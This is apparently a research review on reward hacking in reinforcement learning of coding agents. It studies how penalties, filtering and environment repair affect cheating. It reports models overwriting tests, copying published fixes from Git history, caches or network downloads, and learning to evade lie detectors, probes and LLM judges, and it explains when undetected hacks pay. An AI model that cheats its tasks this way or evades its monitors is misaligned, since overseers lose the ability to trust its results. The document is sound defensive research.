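Khalifa and colleagues next tested whether the cheating spread to ordinary programming. They gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, and from a harder LeetCode collection, and let them see a few of the tests. A language model judged whether solutions that passed those tests were cheating, for example by listing the expected answers instead of computing them.

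For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of passing HumanEval solutions that cheated rose from 3 percent before training to 38 percent after training on the puzzles. On the puzzles, this model overwrote the test, but on HumanEval the trained models wrote answers that fit the visible tests, so they had apparently learned something more general than a single trick.

Penalties on the puzzles reduced this effect too. As the penalty increased, cheating fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on the LeetCode problems. This is encouraging, because nobody penalized cheating on those problems. But the 15 percent on HumanEval is still five times the original rate. Some of the remaining cheating may come from the imitation stage, which the penalties didn't change.

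The judge's labels add some uncertainty because its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The difference between 38 and 15 percent is probably too large for labeling errors to explain, but the smaller LeetCode figures are less certain.

### Evidence from large training runs

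Developers have used penalties in large coding runs that succeeded, but the results don't isolate the effect of the penalties from that of everything else the developers did.

*The Verification Horizon* comes closest to comparing discarding with penalties. The Qwen team trained one model with its monitor and token-level penalties and another without them, then tested both on three versions of SWE-bench.

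| Benchmark | Passed without a flag | Passed with a flag | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

In each cell, the first figure is for the model trained without the monitor and the second is for the model trained with it. The last column is the sum of the other two. On all three benchmarks, the model trained with the monitor passed less often overall but passed without a flag much more often, so a team that looked only at the overall pass rate would have chosen the wrong model.

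The improvement is large, but the same monitor that applied the penalties also counted the hacks. If training taught the model to cheat in ways the monitor missed, those episodes would appear in the first column as honest passes. The team's regular updates to the monitor should have made this less likely, but the results therefore reflect changes to the monitor as well as the penalty.

The first column may also understate the skill of the model trained without the monitor, because every flagged pass counts as a failure, even if the agent looked for a fix, found nothing useful and solved the problem itself. Some of the 20-point average gain could therefore come from the model trained with the monitor solving the same bugs without first looking for the answer. That would still be an improvement in behavior, but the average gain in skill would be less than 20 points.

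Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* is even harder to interpret as evidence about penalties. The team zeroed confirmed hacks, but also added corrected examples to mid-training, cleaned the environments, restricted network access, told the model not to retrieve existing solutions and used another agent to search for remaining exploits. Any of these other measures could have reduced hacking without the zeroing.

The team logged the share of attempts that its grader confirmed as hacks. A low share could mean that zeroing rewards worked, that the cleaned environments offered few opportunities to cheat, or that the grader missed most of the cheating. Even a small error rate matters because each training step used about 25,000 attempts. If 1 percent were undetected hacks, about 250 would keep their full reward at every step.

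To isolate the effect of a penalty, a team would have to train three copies of the model in the same environments with the same fixed monitor. One copy would be penalized for flagged episodes, another would have those episodes discarded, and the third would train as if nothing had been flagged. A monitor that was not used in training would then have to count the hacks in all three.

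## Whether filtering and penalties select for hacks that go undetected

That comparison needs a separate monitor because training against a monitor can change which hacks the model uses as well as how many. Suppose the agent fixing the date parser has several ways to use the leaked fix, and the monitor flags some of them more often than others. Each update then makes the less often flagged ways a little more common, because episodes that use them keep their reward more often. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that a monitor exists and doesn't intend to hide anything.

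Filtering and penalties can select for undetected hacks only if three conditions hold. The monitor has to catch some kinds of hack more often than others, in a way that depends on what the model does. The model has to sometimes use the kinds that are caught less often, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that occurs. Those hacks also have to receive more reward on average than honest work.

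### When a hack pays better than honest work

Let R be the reward for an unnoticed hack, −P the reward for a flagged one, and s the average reward for an honest attempt. If the monitor flags a particular kind of hack with probability d, that hack earns (1 − d)R − dP on average. It pays better than honest work when

d < (R − s) / (R + P)

The probability d is the detection rate for one kind of hack. Recall is the average of d over all the hacks in a sample, so a monitor with high recall may still rarely catch some kinds.

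Suppose a pass receives a reward of 1 and 35 percent of honest attempts pass. If flagged hacks receive 0, hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the monitor catches less than 65 percent of hacks. That threshold falls to 32.5 percent if flagged hacks receive −1, and to about 16 percent if they receive −3.

The next table applies this to four kinds of hack. It gives the average advantage of each kind while hacking is still rare, when the average reward in a group is close to the honest average of 0.35. A discarded episode counts as an advantage of zero.

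| How often the monitor catches the hack | Discard | Zero | Penalize to −1 | Penalize to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.07 | −0.25 | −1.15 | −2.95 |
| 50% | +0.33 | +0.15 | −0.35 | −1.35 |
| 20% | +0.52 | +0.45 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| 10% | +0.59 | +0.55 | +0.45 | +0.25 |

As the penalty grows, fewer kinds of hack raise the model's average reward, and those that still do are the ones the monitor catches least often. With the largest penalty, only the hack that the monitor catches 10 percent of the time keeps becoming more common. The penalty works if the model never finds that hack, but if the hack spreads to nearly every episode, the monitor will flag only a tenth of them.

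With discarding, by contrast, every number in the column is positive, so any hack that the monitor sometimes misses becomes more common relative to honest work. A hack that the monitor catches 90 percent of the time grows a tenth as fast as it would without a monitor, because only a tenth of its episodes affect the update and the discarded ones don't make the hack less likely.

Discarding still favors hacks that are harder to detect, but less strongly than zeroing or penalizing does. The advantage of the least visible hack exceeds that of the most visible one by 0.52 with discarding, 0.8 with zeroing, 1.6 with a penalty to −1 and 3.2 with a penalty to −3. A larger penalty therefore pushes the model more strongly away from visible hacks, and partly toward less visible ones.

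These thresholds also depend on the task, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. On a task that the model solves 80 percent of the time, zeroing stops any hack that the monitor catches more than 20 percent of the time. On a task that it never solves, a zeroed hack still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt unless the monitor always catches it, and a penalty to −1 requires a detection rate above 50 percent. Undetected hacks therefore gain most on hard tasks. Discarding episodes also has a drawback on hard tasks, because it removes or mutes the hardest problems, where shortcuts emerge earliest (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026, *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*).

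### The break-even accuracy in the coding experiments

The same comparison explains why Wong and colleagues calculated an expected reward of 0.8 points for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt in their coding environment. They assumed that the monitor is right 90 percent of the time and that the model solves about 35 percent of problems honestly. A pass earned 3 points, compiling earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3.

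A successful hack starts with 3.5 points and loses 3 points nine times out of ten:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for compiling and an average of 1.05 for passing. The monitor wrongly flags one attempt in ten, which costs 0.3 points on average:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

To find the break-even accuracy, let *a* be the monitor's accuracy on both hacks and honest attempts. A hack then earns 3.5 − 3a, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a). The two are equal when

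a = 1 − s/2

At a solve rate of 35 percent, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5 percent of the time for honest work to earn more reward than hacking. At a solve rate of 20 percent, about where the model started, it has to be right more than 90 percent of the time. A monitor that is 90 percent accurate therefore leaves no margin at the start of training, but a comfortable one after the model has improved.

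The team can lower the required accuracy by checking only attempts that pass. False flags then affect only correct solutions, and the average reward for an honest attempt rises from 1.25 to about 1.45. The break-even accuracy becomes 1/(1 + s), which is about 74 percent at the higher solve rate and 83 percent at the lower one.

Easier problems also reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues made two easier versions of the training set, which the model initially solved 38 and 49 percent of the time, giving break-even accuracies of 81 and 75.5 percent. Even without a monitor, only 60 percent of runs on the easiest set ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the standard set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems had prevented some of the hacking rather than just delaying it.

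The break-even condition can't explain the runs without a monitor, because an unnoticed hack always earns more reward on average than an honest attempt that sometimes fails. The size of that difference in reward probably matters as well, because when more honest attempts pass, the group average is higher and each early hack gets a smaller advantage.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

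The 90 percent figure depends on the monitor being equally likely to catch every hack. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by flipping perfect labels at random. Even the simulated monitor with 70 percent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the realistic monitors.

The result for the 70 percent monitor is surprising because, at a solve rate of 35 percent, hacking should earn 1.4 points and honest work only 0.65. But the realistic monitors are a weak comparison, since most runs with them ended in hacking. On held-out problems, the probe had been right 76 percent of the time and the judge 86 percent, so accuracy there was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work in training.

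In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the same difference in a simpler setting. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. A missed hack has the same effect as a verifier's false positive, because both reward work that should have failed.

Random verifier errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. The models also recovered when the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, because they learned to use another format. The serious damage came when the verifier accepted wrong answers for a reason the models could learn. When it accepted answers that were close to correct, nearly every wrong answer earned reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

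Other runs rewarded any answer that contained a particular word. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy was 85.6 percent with a correct verifier, 64.3 percent when "Certainly" earned the reward, and 0.6 percent when "python" did. With "python", the model learned to write code-like answers that ended in arbitrary numbers. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and complete collapse was possible even when that rate was very low.

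In another run, the shortcut worked only half the time, and the model didn't learn to exploit it. This would be expected from the detection threshold once the model can solve more than half the problems honestly. So a fairly low detection rate can be enough to prevent the hack if the monitor's misses are random and the task is easy.

A model can tolerate only a limited amount of random error in its rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. A Qwen model still reached 72 percent on a math benchmark, compared with about 76 percent without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30 percent. Adding noise to a monitor wouldn't help, because it would lower the average detection rate and leave the least visible hacks as hard to catch as before.

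### A test with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025) test the threshold more directly in a study of deception, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. In one, a company's chief financial officer asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant's instructions include a log of an incident in which an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies the incident.

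The researchers trained a lie-detecting probe on 5 percent of the examples and used it to score the rest. An honest answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. They trained a reward model on preferences based on these scores and used that model to train a policy with GRPO.

With these rewards, the formula gives a threshold of one-third:

(2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3

The models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85 percent of their answers when the detector's recall, the share of lies it caught, was below about 75 percent. They were mostly honest only when recall was higher. If the detector had caught every kind of lie equally often, lying would have stopped earning more reward than honesty once recall passed one third.

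The gap between one-third and three-quarters supports the selection argument. The dishonest models almost always evaded the detector used in training, so its average recall no longer reflected how often it caught their lies. A lie that the detector never catches is worth 2, even if the detector catches 60 percent of lies overall.

The formula doesn't explain why the models were honest at higher recall, since an undetected lie was still worth twice as much as an honest answer. Cundy and Gleave think that at about 90 percent recall, the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn that they were worth more than honest answers. When they used a more accurate reward model, deception generally increased at the same recall. High recall may therefore keep a model honest partly by making successful deception hard for it to discover, and a more capable model might need fewer examples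 to discover it.

Deception also depended on the strength of the KL term, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. With recall around 70 percent, a strong KL term brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers. The default weight in these experiments was 0.1, compared with 0.001 in Wong and colleagues' work, though the two values aren't directly comparable because the rewards differ. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong regularization is practical for the largest models.

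Models trained with DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic levels of detector recall. DPO gives a model no feedback on its own attempts, so the model has less opportunity to find lies that the detector misses. DPO is similar in this respect to filtering examples before reinforcement learning, which worked well in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle.

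One dishonest model's lies scored just low enough to avoid a monitor's flag, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false positives. A team could look for a similar cluster of scores just below its own threshold.

### How often models evaded the monitors

Wong and colleagues found evasion with both kinds of monitor in the coding environment. For probes, they measured representation drift, the change in a probe's score for the same response when the probe is applied to the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. A negative value means that training has changed the activations so that the response looks less suspicious to the probe.

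In all the runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Representation drift came after hacking had become dominant. The drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move many responses below a threshold.

A probe trained on real examples of the hack was harder to evade, but only in repeats of the runs that supplied the examples. The researchers trained a new probe on examples from three hacked runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, the model neither hacked nor showed any drift. In seven other runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but the drift averaged −0.32. A team that trained a probe on hacks from its current run and then continued training would probably get results like those from the seven other runs.

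Drift can occur even when the model never hacks. In the run that began with false flags on about 60 percent of responses, the model learned to produce activations that avoided the flags, and the probe's recall on a separate set of hacks fell from 89 to 48 percent. In the example with zeroing and a 35 percent solve rate, recall would then be below the 65 percent threshold, so hacking would earn more reward on average than trying to solve the task, though it would have earned less at the start of training. A team that tracked only the hacking rate wouldn't notice the drop in recall.

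Judges lost accuracy too. In the first three runs with a Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percent. The researchers then gave the same responses to three judges not used in training. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 34 percent of its accuracy, Kimi K2.5 lost 33 percent and GLM 5.1 lost 30 percent. A new judge may therefore share the old one's weaknesses, though the estimates are uncertain (the 95 percent interval for GLM 5.1 runs from 12 to 48 percent) and better judges or prompts might have lost less accuracy.

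The Qwen judge caught 67 percent of hacks before training. If its recall fell by the same 43 percent, to about 38 percent, and its false positive rate did not change, the penalty needed for honest work to earn more than hacking would rise from about the size of the reward for passing to almost twice that.

More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, even though they had scored about the same in earlier tests. In those tests, GLM 5.1 and the Qwen judge both caught about 67 percent of hacks, with overall accuracies of 85 and 86 percent. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, while those trained against the Qwen judge solved 12.7 percent. Letting the judges reason before answering raised the Qwen judge's accuracy at the end of training but lowered GLM 5.1's.

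Wong and colleagues also report earlier findings that penalizing hacks detected in a model's written reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training Qwen3-8B with several monitors as penalties. The penalty from a probe produced the lowest share of cheating, and the probe still detected shortcuts in the trained model's work, whereas the model evaded a monitor based on the wording of the code. Training the probe on both successful and failed attempts to cheat may have helped it recognize cheating more generally. But the runs lasted only 120 to 360 steps, and longer ones could turn out differently, because drift in Wong and colleagues' experiments appeared after hacking had taken over.

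### What discarding does and doesn't prevent

Discarding should weaken the pressure to evade a monitor but not remove it, according to the arithmetic. Wong and colleagues got a better result with probes. Discarding prevented all measurable drift, although hacks that the probes had missed from the start could still spread.

The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a related reason to keep a detector out of training. Suppose 10 percent of ideas for training an AI system produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If developers try 100 ideas, they get 10 aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

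That calculation works if developers discard each model that fails and train a new one using a different idea. If they instead penalize a model for failing, a small change may be enough for a misaligned model to pass, and the chance that the resulting model is aligned could stay near 10 percent. The post concludes that a misalignment detector is useful for checking a finished model but that training against one is "doomed."

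Discarding episodes is somewhere between these cases. In the first batch, the monitor only filters what the model would have done anyway. But the model then learns from the episodes that remain, and if those include hacks the monitor missed, the next batch will contain more of them. Over hundreds of updates, a filter can change the model's behavior even though it applies no direct penalty.

Even a perfect filter may leave something harmful in the data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found that hacking could increase after training on examples with every successful hack removed. Half of the reasoning traces in those examples still mentioned a test case, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests. Perfect labels failed similarly in Wong and colleagues' experiments, where attempts to replace the tests remained after the researchers discarded the successful hacks.

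*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on validation, argues that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve, because developers need something they haven't trained on to measure alignment. That seems right, but the results with unused judges show that keeping a monitor out of training isn't always enough, because it also has to make different mistakes from those used in training.

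### Whether uncertain detection can deter hacking

Monitors may not need to catch every hack to deter hacking. In *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that developers should put much more work into repairing environments but would never remove every opportunity to hack. A reader replied that they don't have to, because the same "principles apply as in regular policing" and agents will avoid hacking if it usually leads to punishment and they can't tell when it will succeed.

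Besides scoring episodes, the reader's monitor would investigate, set traps in environments that models had hacked before, and adapt to new tricks. The reader also recognized the main weakness, that reinforcement learning could teach agents where hacking goes unpunished.

If a detected hack receives a reward of −3 and the model solves 35 percent of tasks honestly, the monitor has to catch only about one hack in six for hacking to earn no more on average than honest attempts. The model doesn't have to reason about its chances of being caught, because training responds to average rewards. Results from the simulated monitors and the unreliable shortcut in the arithmetic experiment also suggest that a monitor can discourage hacking without catching every hack.

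But both examples used random errors. The lie detectors in Cundy and Gleave's experiments made errors that the models could learn to exploit. The detectors caught well over a third of lies on average, which should have been enough to deter lying, but the models learned to tell lies that the detectors missed. Deterrence requires a sufficient detection rate for every kind of hack that the model is likely to find.

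Random audits could get closer to this. Suppose a team sends 20 percent of passing episodes, chosen at random, to a careful review that catches 90 percent of hacks of every kind. The audits would detect 18 percent of hacks, just above the threshold for a penalty to −3. With zeroing, the team would have to audit 72 percent of passing episodes for the same deterrent effect. The model can't influence which episodes the team selects, but it could still learn hacks that the review misses.

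Large penalties are also less useful when the team divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt hacks and the other seven in its group fail honestly, the hack's advantage is about +2.65 when it goes unnoticed and −2.65 when the monitor catches it, regardless of the penalty's size. The monitor would have to catch more than half of such hacks to discourage them, so auditing 20 percent would not be enough.

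Planting known vulnerabilities could raise the detection rate. *Reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation* proposes doing this and severely punishing any model that uses one. Use of a planted vulnerability is easy to detect because the team knows exactly what it looks like. If the model can't distinguish planted vulnerabilities from real ones, punishing it for using the planted ones should discourage it from using either kind. If it can, it will learn to avoid only the planted ones.

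Deterrence may also fail to carry over to deployment. A model that never hacks in training might have learned to avoid cheating, or to cheat only when it is likely to get away with it. The reader who proposed policing acknowledged this and thought developers would also have to teach models moral values. Good behavior under a monitor is limited evidence, since in one run a probe lost almost half its recall without any visible hacking.

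### Appeals, audits and independent checks

A broader version of the reply treats reward hacking as an institutional problem. Its premise is that no reward describes exactly what developers want, so a model under enough optimization pressure will eventually find the gaps. Developers can patch the gaps one at a time, but models will get better at finding them. The proposed alternative is a training system with some of the safeguards of a court.

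If a task were impossible or a verifier were wrong, the model could appeal with evidence that another judge could check. After each episode, the model would report any cheating, and its reward for the report would depend only on the report's accuracy. A separate reviewer would resolve disagreements between the report and the verifier. Difficult cases would go to stronger reviewers and eventually to people. The separate reviewer would also audit a random sample of episodes in which the model had reported no cheating and the verifier had found none. The verifiers would keep a record of past hacks and use it to design new tests.

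None of the experiments discussed here tested this whole system, but the threshold shows what its parts could do. Appeals raise the reward for honesty where it is otherwise lowest, on impossible tasks. There s is 0, so with zeroing, any hack that the monitor sometimes misses earns more on average than honesty. If a correct appeal earned 0.5, only hacks detected less than 50 percent of the time would earn more on average than the appeal.

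Mowshowitz recounts an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained in 80 flawed environments went from hacking 37 percent of the time to 97 percent when tasks were impossible. That model had learned to hack unusually often, so the figures don't describe ordinary models, but they suggest that a model already prone to hacking can do it much more when it can't complete a task honestly.

Appeals create a new reward that a model could exploit. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, an accepted appeal earns 0.5, and the model solves a difficult task 10 percent of the time. Falsely reporting the task as impossible would earn more reward on average than attempting it if the judge accepted more than 20 percent of false appeals. To discourage this, the proposal requires evidence and rewards the model for accurately predicting whether its appeal will succeed. These measures should help when the evidence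 is easy to check, such as when a required file is missing, but would help less when the dispute is about an ambiguous instruction.

Using several checks helps less when they tend to miss the same hacks. If two monitors each missed 30 percent of hacks and their errors were independent, both would miss only 9 percent. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes. The three unused judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments also lost accuracy on hacks that had developed against another judge. A second check is more likely to help if it uses different evidence, such as a record of the commands the agent ran, than if it is another language model reading the same answer.

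Verifiers would also have to keep improving as the policy changed. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. If detected hacks received zero reward and honest attempts succeeded 35 percent of the time, the first rate would be just high enough to make wrong answers earn less reward on average than honest attempts, and the second would be far too low. A record of past hacks would help a verifier recognize familiar tricks, but it couldn't guarantee a high detection rate for new ones.

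The proposal's most practical use may be to find environments that need repair. In the version in *Reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation*, a security expert would quickly confirm any report that the judges upheld. Developers would then fix or withdraw the environment and check others for the same flaw. They might also review past episodes and rewind the run if too many had exploited it. Repairing the environment removes the reward for a hack even in episodes where the monitor would miss it.

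## Repairing the environment

Repairing the date parser environment means removing every copy of the published fix that the agent could reach, and grading the agent's work somewhere it can't interfere.

A team that works from a list of known hacks will miss the ones nobody has seen yet. *Avalon-M1* therefore started from what an agent could do and assumed that it would use any capability the environment gave it. The agents had administrator access inside the sandbox and could rewrite almost any file there, including compilers and system libraries, so the developers trusted only what was outside it.

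### Preparing a repository task

The first step is to remove the project's later history, which the agent could otherwise list with a single Git command. *Avalon-M1* also describes less obvious leaks. In SWE-smith, a dataset made by inserting bugs into working code, the bug was an uncommitted change, so the agent could use Git to see the change and undo it. In about a fifth of one set of MiMo coding tasks (519 of 2,698), the finished implementation was still on the main branch. The developers now rebuild each repository so that nothing later than the starting commit is reachable through commits, branches, tags or Git's log of past positions.

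Removing too much Git data can hurt honest work. Earlier commits can help an agent learn when and why a piece of code changed, so Xiaomi's team keeps the history up to the starting commit. Some projects also read their version number from Git tags and won't build without them.

The next step is to delete copies of the fix outside Git. Developers may build a project with the official fix applied, and the build can leave the fixed code in compiled files, logs or caches. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training one agent on several kinds of task, reports that models recovered finished code from build directories, package archives and caches in its CodeWorld tasks, which ask for new features. In one early run, agents exploited exposed solutions in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld episodes, but in 42.84 percent of the episodes that earned a reward.

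Xiaomi's cleanup removes build logs, leftover patches, compiled versions of the project and any cache that might contain the solution, including caches outside the repository. It keeps third-party packages because the agent needs them to rebuild the project offline. Deleting one by mistake could make a legitimate fix impossible to test.

Once the disk is clean, the team has to restrict the network. He et al. saw agents download source code with `wget`, `curl`, `pip` and Python's own networking library. A rule against `curl` would stop only one of these, so it is safer to enforce the block outside the sandbox, where it applies to connections made by any program.

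Some tasks need downloads, though, so a complete block would make them unsolvable. *Avalon-M1* uses rules that allow or refuse each request by its host, path and type. Even an approved package service can leak the fix. The public download service for Go packages, for example, will supply later commits of the project the agent is repairing, as well as forks that carry the same code, so the rules have to deny those requests before they allow the service in general. Setup often needs wider access than the agent should have, so *Avalon-M1* switches to the stricter rules before the agent's first command and closes every connection opened under the setup rules.

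The hidden tests need protection too. If they are in the sandbox while the agent works, it can read them and write code that passes only those tests. To prevent this, *Avalon-M1* copied the tests into a randomly named directory when the agent submitted its work, and deleted them after grading.

Feedback from the grader can reveal the same information. This was the most widespread fault the developers found, and 60 environments returned some part of the reference answer to the agent. SWE-rebench V2, a large collection of repository tasks, returned the name and result of every hidden test after each failed submission. The repaired environments return only whether the work is correct, its score and some counts. This gives honest agents less help with debugging, but they can still run the project's visible tests.

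When the agent finishes, the training system should export its changes as a patch, apply the patch to a clean copy of the starting repository in a new sandbox, and run the hidden tests there. Zhang and colleagues grade CodeWorld this way. Anything else the agent altered, such as a system tool it replaced, stays in the old sandbox. This method also prevents the agent from planting a file containing its own reward, which one of the graders in *Avalon-M1* allowed. The patch might still edit the tests, so the system has to restore the original test files before running them.

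Honest work can fail in a fresh sandbox if it depends on something outside the patch, such as a newly installed package or a generated file that Git ignores. The agent's instructions should therefore state what counts as part of the submission. The sandbox also can't distinguish copied code from original code, so a patch containing the published fix will pass unless the cleanup and network rules come first.

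The team also has to decide what happens when grading fails. *Avalon-M1* rejects a design in which grading would stop with an error whenever a protective layer failed, because an agent could disable that layer and turn every grade into an error. Teams often leave infrastructure failures out of the training update, as Zhang and colleagues do, so an agent that could crash the grader could avoid bad grades.

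### Checking that an honest solution still works

Each of these changes can break a task, and a broken task gives honest work a reward of zero. Before training, the team should run the tests on the untouched code and again with the official fix applied. Tests for the bug must fail the first time and pass the second, while tests of existing behavior must pass both times. Xiaomi's team requires the same results in eight repeated runs, which catches tests that pass or fail at random.

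In *One to More, More to One*, a paper on training separate experts for different kinds of software task, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also rerun the tests with the official fix. They check for tests that give inconsistent results and tests that have stopped working over time.

Passing these checks shows that a correct patch can earn the reward, but not that the instructions contain enough information to write one. He et al. found that 18,033 of SWE-smith's 59,136 tasks, about 30 percent, had an empty problem statement. The official fix could pass every test on such a task, even though an honest agent would have to guess what was wrong.

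To catch problems like this, Xiaomi's team had a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged each attempt, and compared its judgment with the reward. If a correct solution had failed, the tests were probably too strict or had not run properly. If an incorrect solution had passed, the tests were probably too weak. Repeating this comparison after a repair would also show whether the repair had removed something that honest agents need.

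Stricter checks can also wrongly reject good work. In *Avalon-M1*, 23 environments needed fixes for faults that included blocking honest builds and hiding results from the agent. The developers' network system can log what a new rule would block without blocking it, so a team can check the log for legitimate requests before turning the rule on.

### MiMo-V2.6's search for remaining exploits

A repaired environment has to go through both the solvability check and another search for hacks. Anthropic similarly required every repaired environment to pass recertification. Xiaomi gave the search to a dedicated "hack agent", whose job was to earn the reward by any route the developers had missed.

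According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the team first cleaned the environments and restricted their network access. It then gave the hack agent examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project. The agent tried these exploits in the prepared environments and looked for new ones. It found many that the team had not seen in training and that the cleanup did not cover.

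The team used these findings to improve the cleanup and the access rules, then ran the hack agent again on the updated environments. The agent found more weaknesses, so the team repaired those and repeated the search. One round isn't enough, perhaps partly because an agent has little need to look for harder exploits until the team closes the easy ones.

The team stopped when the hack agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment, so by this rule the final share of hackable environments was zero. *MiMo-V2.6* charts the share for each round, but its text gives only the end point.

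Improving the shared cleanup procedure should help more than patching environments one at a time, because it also applies to environments where the hack agent missed the same leak.

After the search found nothing, Xiaomi's team kept auditing episodes during training because it assumed the policy might discover shortcuts as it changed. It used what it found to tighten the environments further. The share of attempts its grader confirmed as hacks stayed below 2 percent throughout training for both the Pro and Flash models. That is low for repository tasks, but if the figure covers all the roughly 25,000 attempts in each step, there could have been up to about 500 confirmed hacks per step in environments where the search had found nothing.

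### How other teams closed the same leaks

Other teams faced similar leaks but chose different safeguards. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on a model for command-line work, describes the most varied set, with protections that depend on the type of task.

| Training system | Git history | Network | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Ends at the starting commit | Isolated at the container | Hack agent before training, audits during it |
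| Zhang and colleagues | No history that exposes the fix | No restriction listed | No leftover builds or installed copies; original tests restored before grading |
| He and colleagues | Hidden from the agent, with Git commands disabled | Approved services only | Logs that AI agents search for hacks |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Ends at the starting commit for repository tasks | Restricted, or commands screened, depending on the environment | Blocked actions return an explanation |
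| *Avalon-M1* | Nothing after the starting commit is reachable | Rules for each host, path and type of request | Audits every one to three days |

Hiding Git, as He and colleagues do, is the simplest approach. It doesn't depend on finding every branch and tag that leads to the fix, and it would also prevent an agent from undoing SWE-smith's uncommitted bugs. But programmers constantly use Git to review their own edits, and a model trained without it gets no practice at this. Hiding Git may still be sensible for a small model trained on about 6,000 tasks, but a company training a general coding agent would probably prefer to keep Git and clean its history.

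Zhang and colleagues list repairs that would stop a model from copying code out of a build directory, but they don't mention blocking a download of the same code. Their examples of hacks all involve local copies, so these repairs may have been enough for the behavior they had seen. The hacks that He and colleagues observed suggest that a team should restrict internet access before an agent tries to use it.

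The fix can also leak through the instructions. Zhao and colleagues built tasks from merged code changes and had a language model write each problem statement. Because that model might give away part of the answer, they rejected statements that mentioned the paths of source or test files or included code added by the fix, apart from standard boilerplate. However, some real bug reports name the faulty file, so a very strict filter makes the tasks less like ordinary work.

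*IQuest-Q1* adapts its safeguards to the task. For ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct a program from its compiled version, the developers build a new container with only the compiled program and its documentation, so there is no original repository to remove. For tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, they delete the Git history unless the task needs it, in which case they check each command before it runs.

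Unusually, these checks don't end the episode when they block an action. The agent receives an explanation and can continue without the forbidden access. Suppose the agent working on the date parser tries to download the newest release, is refused, and then repairs the parser itself. Ending the episode at the refusal would have lost a useful example, especially if the rule had blocked a legitimate request by mistake.

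The drawback is that an agent loses only a turn when it attempts a hack. If its honest repair then passes, training also reinforces the attempted download, unless the team masks the blocked turn. A precise explanation might also help the policy learn what the rule covers and find a request the rule doesn't cover. This risk is much greater when the rule recognizes particular commands, as IQuest's blocking rules do, than when the network refuses every unapproved connection.

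Behavior can spread during training when it carries little penalty, as Zhang and colleagues saw with faulty tool calls. On a set of office tasks, their system rejected badly formatted calls and let the agent continue, but the model judge hardly penalized the errors. One episode earned full reward despite 90 rejected calls in 144 turns. Two training steps later, every episode from these tasks contained rejected calls, and they affected 94 percent of all turns.

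Neither subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each error nor shortening the episodes prevented another collapse. Training stayed stable only after the team began ending an episode, with no reward, at the first malformed call. This suggests that a team that lets episodes continue should track how often agents try blocked actions. It doesn't show that a team should end every episode in which an agent tries something forbidden, because formatting errors are not hacks and the final setup also kept the earlier repairs.

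### When a repair moves the hack elsewhere

An agent still has an incentive to find the fix after the later history is removed from a repository. In the *Avalon-M1* audit of the OpenSWE dataset, mentioned earlier, 24 of 66 sessions turned to GitHub after the developers had scrubbed the history. Those 24 sessions earned about 87 percent of all the reward. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from network fetches.

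A team that checked only for reads of the Git history would have concluded that the repair had worked, even though most of the reward was still going to copied code.

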